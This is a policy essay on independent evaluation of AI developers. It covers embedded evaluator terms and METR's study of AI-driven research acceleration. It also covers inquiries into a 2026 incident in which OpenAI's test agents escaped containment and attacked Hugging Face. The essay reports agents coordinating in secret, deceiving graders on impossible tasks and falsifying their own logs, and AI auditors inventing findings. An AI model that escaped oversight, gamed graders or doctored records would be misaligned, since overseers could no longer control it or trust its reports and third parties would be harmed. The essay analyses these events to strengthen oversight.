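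The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest terms. A dash marks a term that is unclear from the announcements and press reports cited here.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluators | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Apollo | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each embedded staff member |
| Models and records | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and architecture | Agreed models, periods and claims, with relevant code, training data and intermediate versions | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw reasoning; selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
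| Employees | May share information as they would with a colleague | Approved employees selected by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | – |
| Payment | None, though METR accepts free access and usage credits | – | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Redaction right | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
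| Who sees the full report | – | – | The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Disputes | METR can criticise redactions publicly | Apollo can explain publicly how redactions affect its conclusions | OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and the board committee; Transluce can also disclose the effect of restrictions |

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, technical difficulty or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. That promise is useful, but Apollo may find it hard to verify, since a file that embarrasses OpenAI could also contain a trade secret. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI will decide each request. Transluce will then report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. This should at least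 help readers tell a thorough investigation from one limited by repeated refusals.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because Apollo's argument for embedding depends partly on risks that arise before release. If Transluce found that an unreleased model regularly deceived its users inside OpenAI, it could take the finding directly to the board committee but could not tell the public. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers and has some authority, but it is still part of the company's own governance. OpenAI could let Transluce report such a finding to a regulator in confidence, which would protect its secrets equally well.

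None of these pilots will produce quick answers. Transluce planned to start its six-week pilot in early December, so it should finish around mid-January, and it plans a more complete assessment in early 2027. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Transluce also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. That study would be especially useful, because good tests do little for safety if the people who decide on releases ignore them.

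### Employee-like access

Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems in September, matching a commitment Anthropic had just made. Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's messages on Slack, its staff chat service, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR carried by WXPR. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks OpenAI chose four credible partners and that the programme plausibly meets the company's commitment under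 the White House Accord. But he concludes that it does not meet Altman's earlier pledge, which OpenAI's announcement didn't mention.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its first trial, in July and August, admitted two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices OpenAI issued them never left the building. Six people for four months is a considerable advance on that trial.

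The lack of standards is a weaker explanation for the gap between Altman's promise and OpenAI's terms. Anthropic had given METR much wider access a month earlier, the AI Evaluator Forum had already published minimum conditions in AEF-1, and Altman had made his promise without waiting for a standard. Critics would have had less to object to if OpenAI had called the programme a limited pilot for a later scheme that would treat evaluators much like employees.

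The inquiries into Enron and Boeing depended on what employees had written to each other at the time, so evaluators' access to Slack is worth arguing about. A safety case for L4 might state that Larkfield's engineers investigated every warning, while their messages might show that they ran out of time on Thursday and agreed to ignore the last three. An evaluator who sees only the safety case would have little reason to ask about those warnings.

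### Employees who want to talk

At Anthropic, an engineer can raise a concern with METR much as she would with a colleague. At OpenAI, Apollo may talk freely only with employees the company has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, its researchers must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved.

Apollo also cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule is sensible because an employee can be mistaken and a rumour could unfairly damage the company. But some facts exist only in people's memories. If a manager told an engineer in the corridor to stop looking for problems, no document would record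 it, and OpenAI would decide whether Apollo could publish it.

The approval rule will matter most to people who are nervous about their employer. An OpenAI engineer in the position of Boeing's representative could approach Apollo, but would know that Apollo had to involve OpenAI before discussing anything important. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them link their dismissal to their contact with evaluators. Even if they are wrong, their colleagues may now hesitate to volunteer information.

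The private interviews METR proposes are a better model. Developers could still require evaluators to keep trade secrets confidential and to check what they hear before publishing it. Legislators could help by protecting employees who talk to an approved evaluator. California's SB 53 protects reports made to public authorities or within the company, but it may not cover these interviews.

### Helpers and checkers

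Goodfire's work at OpenAI differs from that of the other three. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its researchers will watch training runs, find unwanted behaviour and help OpenAI correct it. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

Goodfire is closer to a second party than to an independent auditor, because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own use. Mowshowitz similarly writes that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, perhaps more than an audit would, because Goodfire can help fix a problem while training is still under way. But the public should not count it as an independent check. If Goodfire helped to debug a training run and was later asked whether that run was safe, it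 would be judging its own work.

The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. The reported offer also shows that an evaluator's skills can be very valuable to the company it evaluates, which might tempt some evaluators to please a possible buyer.

In a similar case, Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture announced in September that specialists from Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards with access "comparable to an employee's". The two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding this kind of work, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. The details were still unsettled, and in October Anthropic said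 that its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with narrower access and publication rights.

Accenture makes its money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. In December 2025 it announced that about 30,000 of its staff would train on Anthropic's Claude models. A finding that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's main business, even if Anthropic paid nothing for the evaluation. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position at Enron because of its consulting work.

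Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include having no stake in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not appear to fully meet them. Its experience of how customers use Claude could make its tests more realistic, but METR or another evaluator without consulting clients should check Accenture's most important conclusions.

### A critical review

METR had already disagreed with Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

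METR concluded that Anthropic had not made an adequate case that the risk was very low, but it did not conclude that the risk was high. METR later revised its review and published both versions, with an appendix explaining the differences. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the model. METR saw some of that evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the public report.

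At least one evaluator that depends on a developer for access kept that access after publishing a strict report. Three months after METR's review appeared, Anthropic gave METR far more data than before, and in October it gave METR's staff desks. METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

METR's fame may have protected it, because journalists would have noticed if Anthropic had dropped its best-known critic soon after a bad review. A small new evaluator with no reputation would be much easier to drop, and the public might never learn that it had written a critical report.

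### How fast Anthropic is moving

In its largest investigation of Anthropic, METR studied how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. If AI systems make it much faster to build better AI systems, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. METR's staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November.

Anthropic gave them figures on its training runs and computing power, test results for unreleased models, its forecasts, and interviews with employees. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stressed that the study began well before the embedding scheme and was separate from it.

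METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

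METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but considered this number very uncertain. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees had given them with little thought and because a faster engineer does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

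The study may exaggerate the speed-up because the index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast. The study could also understate the speed-up if automating more research tasks accelerates progress further.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model counts as "highly capable" if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier rate, which is close enough to double that reasonable people could disagree. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who was not describing her own study, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz quotes her comment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

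An external review can become compulsory if a model reaches the threshold. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy. An evaluator can therefore supply the best available evidence, but Anthropic decides whether a model has reached the threshold.

### What readers can check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the study, and METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered. According to the translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a table in METR's report lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

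Readers can examine the test scores of Anthropic's released models and rerun many of the tests. But Mowshowitz points out that the scores of those models alone could also mean that Anthropic made one unusual jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The case for a lasting acceleration is stronger with the unreleased models included, but nobody outside the company can test those. An earlier Anthropic estimate, which excluded the newest models, was 1.7.

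METR also found no sign of an obstacle that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so readers cannot judge whether METR overlooked a shortage of data or computing power. METR was not confident in the finding. Its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and its staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

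McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the information was commercially sensitive and could have given other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would make the risks worse. The danger of speeding up other developers is a good reason for secrecy, for the public as much as for Anthropic. But the same redactions serve both purposes, so an outsider cannot tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much for business. The company was then preparing to go public, which made its commercial secrets especially valuable.

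Evaluators' right to describe redactions has improved unevenly.

- In 2025, METR's Lucas Sato could list what was missing from its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. It was mainly details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and background on an interim report, and he wrote that none of it affected the conclusions.
- Early in 2026, METR studied the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies approved which non-public facts could appear. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.
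- After the summer trial at OpenAI, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report on flaws in its monitoring and agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not independently disclose redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.
- In November, METR could disclose that there were redactions and explain their importance, but most of its best evidence about Anthropic was secret.

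This is partly a result of deeper access. An evaluator who only sends questions to a public model can publish nearly everything, while one who reads a developer's training plans learns mostly things that the developer wants to hide. Anthropic's newer terms, which allow redactions only in predefined categories, should leave more evidence in the published report than its terms for the November study did, but how much more will depend on the categories. If one of them covers anything that could help a competitor, Anthropic could remove much of the same evidence again.

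Another evaluator, or a government body with the right staff, could solve part of this problem without publishing any secrets. It could read METR's full report and the evidence behind it, then tell the public whether it agreed. METR's estimate of a doubled pace depends heavily on judgement, so an honest second team might well estimate 1.5 times instead, which would still be useful to know. The FRONTIER Act would give the government the unredacted reports of licensed evaluators, but nobody currently has a general right to read METR's.

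### Money, staff and dependence

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for assessing developers' risks. It does accept access and tokens (credits for using a model) from companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes the same arrangement. Free tokens are a smaller problem than fees, but if an evaluator relies on them for its other research, that research would suffer if a developer withdrew them.

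An evaluator that refuses fees can still be tempted to be lenient, because it depends on the developer for access. If Larkfield shut out a donor-funded evaluator after a strict report, the evaluator could still pay its staff, but it would have no model to evaluate, and donors might prefer to support one with better access. The evaluator could understand this without any threat from the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and can decline to renew the arrangement, so they keep much of the power that Gujarat's polluters lost when a random draw assigned their auditors.

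Donations also have to pay for a growing amount of work. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes plans to assess AI companies periodically for the risk that they lose control of their systems, and to combine the results into public, industry-wide assessments. Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in expanding evaluation. If evaluators with consulting businesses can grow much faster than those that refuse payment, the field could soon have plenty of staff but much less independence. A compulsory levy on developers would help independent evaluators keep up.

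People also move between developers and evaluation groups. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Evaluation groups need people who know how developers work, and a former employee may know where to look for problems. But an evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic might hesitate to embarrass it. Brundage and colleagues would require cooling-off periods at their second level of assurance. This seems reasonable for embedded staff, if the periods are short enough not to deter the few people who can do the job.

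Measures that protect developers' secrets can also make evaluators less effective. METR keeps its embedded team's work at Anthropic separate even from METR researchers who work with the company on other projects. Anthropic is unlikely to have agreed to such deep access without a similar separation. But Apollo argued that outside evaluators are useful because they can learn from several developers and apply that experience to all of them. If the team at Anthropic discovers a new way in which models hide bad behaviour, it should be able to warn METR's team at OpenAI, at least in general terms. Developers could agree in advance on what evaluators may share for safety reasons, as INPO passes lessons between nuclear plants.

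Even with better terms, there are too few evaluators. METR had between 21 and 50 employees at the start of 2026, so the six at Anthropic may be from an eighth to more than a quarter of its staff. Placing six people at each of five developers would take 30, and METR might not have that many.

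## Investigations after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person had told them to. Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar attacks by their own models, according to TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı*, a Turkish news report. Most of the evidence about such an incident is on the developer's computers, so outside investigators need either an invitation or a legal power to find out what happened. Investigators of both kinds looked into the Hugging Face attack.

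### OpenAI's account of itself

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July and published a technical report on 26 August. The agents were being tested on hacking, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI writes that the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and that it did not detect suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July. Hugging Face had already announced an intrusion on 16 July. According to Willison's reconstruction of events from a talk OpenAI gave (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026), the company learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had been invalid for days.

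The report contains several admissions that a cautious lawyer might have preferred to leave out:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
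- On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of that service. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. The events that led to the attack started the next day.

OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered. It accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them more bluntly as warnings that the company missed and failed to act on.

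A developer's report on itself can be candid, but a reader cannot tell what it omits. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working as OpenAI's adviser, which makes it a second party. Anyone trying to hold OpenAI to account would also want to know why the staff let the test continue on 27 June and who had the authority to overrule them. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

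### Six days on site

OpenAI also asked for an outside inquiry. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the inquiry's terms in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for the evaluator METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They agreed the terms with OpenAI on 29 July. METR took no payment, as usual, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence.

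The original plan allowed two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI supplied roughly 285 transcripts for that visit, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. It had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited it back twice, for six days in all. By the end, the team had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board, and had spoken with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. If the inquiry had ended on schedule, it would have relied on less than a quarter of those transcripts, all selected by the company under investigation. OpenAI deserves credit for offering the extra visits, since it had no obligation to do so.

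The limits on the questions stayed in place. OpenAI chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the models, the agents' conduct and the test. The team could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation or its planned repairs. It also could not ask whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour. The questions did not cover the decision of 27 June, although it fell within the period. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it, so nobody independent has checked the admissions listed above.

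The team also could not run the model responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. METR thinks a thorough inquiry requires running every model involved, trying to reproduce the behaviour, and searching the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that a narrower inquiry can give the public basic facts sooner, and this one did.

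OpenAI could redact anything non-public beyond the general scope and terms. The team's private report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to 30, and the team paraphrased some of the rest. The published version opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Few auditors admit to such pressure. In this case, the pressure came from concern for future inquiries by anyone, as well as for METR's own relations with developers.

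### What the outsiders added

The two reports came out on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists OpenAI's report at 37 pages and the outside team's at 91. OpenAI's report explains how the agents got out and what they reached, while the outside team concentrated on how the agents worked together and why.

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group.

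The outside team also disagreed with OpenAI about the motive. According to OpenAI, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold models, data and solutions relevant to their tasks. The team concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, a flaw that the test's designers estimate affects 30% to 40% of its target programs. Those agents had quickly found a way to produce the right answer, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got it. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

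The reason for a model's behavior affects what its developer should repair. If Larkfield believed L4 had broken into another company to steal an answer key, it might move the key. If L4 broke in because its task was impossible and it was trying to deceive the grader, Larkfield would also have to examine its tests and training.

The agents also worked on disguising their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had made the log show something other than what happened. All the cases the team found were small trials, but it could not rule out better disguises that it had missed. This is a problem for anyone who investigates by reading logs.

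### Using a suspect to read the evidence

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), far more than three people could read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it.

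Wijk and colleagues report that their AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, so one summary failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The team did not catch the analysts lying, but was not confident that it would have. Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt later wrote that the analysts' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The magazine, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, concluded that the investigation was not exactly a complete study. But the team says that an inquiry like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

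Such reading is more reliable for some questions than for others. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested several models on agent transcripts that people had already labelled for misconduct. When the models were set to wrongly flag 5% of innocent transcripts, the best ones caught nearly all the cheating on tasks and around 80% of the cases in which an agent hid its abilities.

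If 50 of 1,300 transcripts contained hidden misconduct, an AI auditor that did as well as in the harder of those two tests would find 40, miss 10 and wrongly flag about 63. A team could check the 103 flagged transcripts, at least in part. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If the same 50 transcripts were among 30,000, the auditor would wrongly flag about 1,500 and still miss 10. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not yet good enough when it is important to catch nearly every case.

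Most of the Hugging Face findings, such as the finding that hundreds of agents joined an attack, do not depend on any one transcript. The finding that no agent succeeded in erasing its tracks is weaker, because a single missed case would overturn it. Future investigators could at least use a model from a different developer, though that would give a rival's product access to a company's secrets.

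### When the tester causes the harm

Developers also let other organisations run dangerous tests. The security company Irregular, for example, runs hacking tests for AI developers. Meta blamed an incident in tests run with Irregular on a misconfiguration by its partner, and Google confirmed a similar case. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI also had an incident involving Irregular, which OpenAI described as separate from the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April.

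"Misconfigured" describes a fault without identifying who made it. Suppose a developer, Larkfield, gives its model L4 to a contractor for testing with the safeguards off. The contractor leaves a connection open, and within a day L4 is inside a hospital's network. The contractor controls the test environment. Larkfield knows the most about how dangerous L4 is, chose the contractor and switched off the safeguards. The hospital has no contract with either and may not learn for weeks that a test caused the breach.

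It seems best to hold Larkfield liable to the hospital and let it recover the money from its contractor. Larkfield can pay, and it can refuse to hand over L4 until someone has checked the setup. If Larkfield owed the hospital the same compensation after an internal test, hiring a contractor would not add to its liability, so this rule need not push developers to run dangerous tests in-house, where outsiders learn less. A regulator would still need some power over the contractor, because a testing company that works for several developers can repeat one mistake with all of their models, and each client might see only its own incident.

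The contractor also shouldn't investigate its own part in the breach, and neither should a client that wants to blame it. An investigator would need the settings from one and the transcripts from the other, but a contract between the two may prevent either from talking to the investigator.

Self-investigation is also a problem when the tester is a government body. In August the UK AI Security Institute published an incident report on unsanctioned actions by AI agents during its own hacking tests. Wijk and colleagues cite the report and note that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. The institute did well to publish, as it had no obvious commercial reason to and some political reasons not to. But like OpenAI, it wrote the report on itself, and no regulator oversees its tests. If one of its agents did serious damage, ministers would naturally ask the institute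 for expert advice on what had gone wrong.

In Britain, a separate branch investigates aviation accidents so that the authority that regulates airlines does not judge its own mistakes. A public testing body for AI could have a similar arrangement at little cost. The body would need a named outside investigator and a duty to preserve its records.

### A breach in June

California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company's models also accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The Australian case involved a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to the lawsuit, after the attack on Hugging Face, which ended on 13 July, OpenAI and others identified further attacks, including some on foreign government databases containing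 sensitive health information. Even if the models gained access on 30 June, nearly two weeks passed before anyone recognised the breach and could have notified Australia.

For a victim, it matters how long the developer takes to notice that its agents got in and how long it then takes to tell someone, but reporting laws usually shorten only the second delay. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report, and a developer that monitors its agents badly discovers incidents late. If Larkfield took 60 days to notice a breach and reported it the next morning, it would meet a 72-hour deadline. A rival that noticed in an hour but took four days to report would break the law. A regulator should therefore ask for the date of access as well as the date of discovery, and treat a long gap between them as a failure in itself.

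A developer also decides whether odd behaviour counts as an incident. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI found the interactions in a review of its models' unanticipated behaviour. The two agencies could have looked for the traffic on their own websites, but they would have had to know there was something to look for.

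### Authorities with legal powers

By autumn, several public bodies were investigating. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was looking into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can demand documents and sue over unfair or deceptive business practices. Senator Josh Hawley also opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September, and Australian parliamentarians have held a hearing.

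Legislators can publicly ask questions that no contract would allow an invited evaluator to ask. They can also hear from evaluators directly. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But a legislative inquiry cannot fine a company or order it to change a test. The FTC could end up in court with a developer, though its investigations are confidential at this stage and often take years.

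The American states have been faster. Fifteen of them jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. That announcement says OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July, but the model was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The error is small, but a prosecutor who asked only about released models would get few useful documents about this attack. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless it met conditions including third-party oversight. If the court agreed, OpenAI could continue that work only under outside oversight, which no American law in force yet requires.

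### California's complaint

California went furthest. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Its first page cites the state's general unfair competition law and its public nuisance law as the legal basis, but not SB 53. This may help the state if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, whose preemption clause exempts general consumer protection laws.

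The most important new fact in the complaint is that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has called these "known incidents", but the count is OpenAI's own, and IBTimes UK points out that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. Still, the disclosure gave the attorney general at least a partial answer to whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a pattern, which the outside team had no permission to examine.

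Bonta says he obtained little else and accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. According to the complaint, the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to, and that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major developer has found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other developers have had similar incidents, which is a good argument for investigating them too but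 a weak one for leaving OpenAI alone.

No court has ruled on any of this, and the complaint presents only one side's case. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's report, the company noticed suspicious activity first and then contacted Hugging Face. In both accounts, OpenAI found out roughly a week after the attack, but they differ on whether its monitoring worked at all. A trial could settle which account is right.

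The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every customer who had read a misleading statement. Of the three remedies, the order to change its practices is the one that could affect how OpenAI tests its next model.

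### Invitation and compulsion

| | METR and Redwood | California Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| How they got in | OpenAI's invitation | Subpoenas, then a lawsuit |
| Who set the questions | OpenAI and the team, by agreement | The state, within its legal powers |
| What they obtained | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, talks with nine researchers | By the state's account, public material and a few dozen redacted messages; the figure of more than 80 losses of control |
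| First public findings | 26 August, four weeks after agreeing terms | 16 November, about seven weeks after the subpoena |
| If OpenAI refuses | The team can object, and report the refusal if OpenAI accepts the wording | The state can ask a court to compel an answer |

The invited team got much better evidence, and got it much sooner. It read the agents' messages to one another, unredacted as far as it could tell, and could ask the people who had assembled the data to explain it. An attorney general's office might have received the same 1.2 million entries on hard drives and needed months to find someone who could interpret them.

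A legal investigator can take its time. If the California case survives the early motions, the state can demand internal messages, question employees under oath and ask a judge to overrule claims of secrecy. It could learn who decided on 27 June to let the test run, and what they knew. The state doesn't need OpenAI's goodwill to investigate future cases, so it has no reason to soften its findings to preserve access.

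The two kinds of inquiry can also interfere with each other. The state's case covers much of what the outside team had already described publicly. A developer's lawyers will notice that, and may advise against inviting outside investigators next time. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted outside investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board. The commenter also wanted legislators to consider making such inquiries compulsory after sufficiently severe incidents.

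The National Transportation Safety Board is a useful model for investigating AI incidents, mainly because it separates finding the cause from assigning blame. It can subpoena evidence, it decides what to publish, and it relies on the manufacturer's engineers for expertise without letting them write the conclusions. Federal law also keeps its conclusions on the cause of a crash out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it a little safer for a company to be candid. Victims can still sue, but they have to prove their case with other evidence.

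A public investigation of an AI incident would need to start quickly. OpenAI's agents could alter some of their own records, and the company cut off access to the main model before any outsider could query it. A law could require a developer to preserve the models, logs and staff messages from the day it discovers a serious incident, and to admit a public investigator within, for example, 72 hours. The investigator could bring in people from METR or Redwood, who already know how to read such records, and pay them with public money so they wouldn't have to worry about whether the developer would invite them back.
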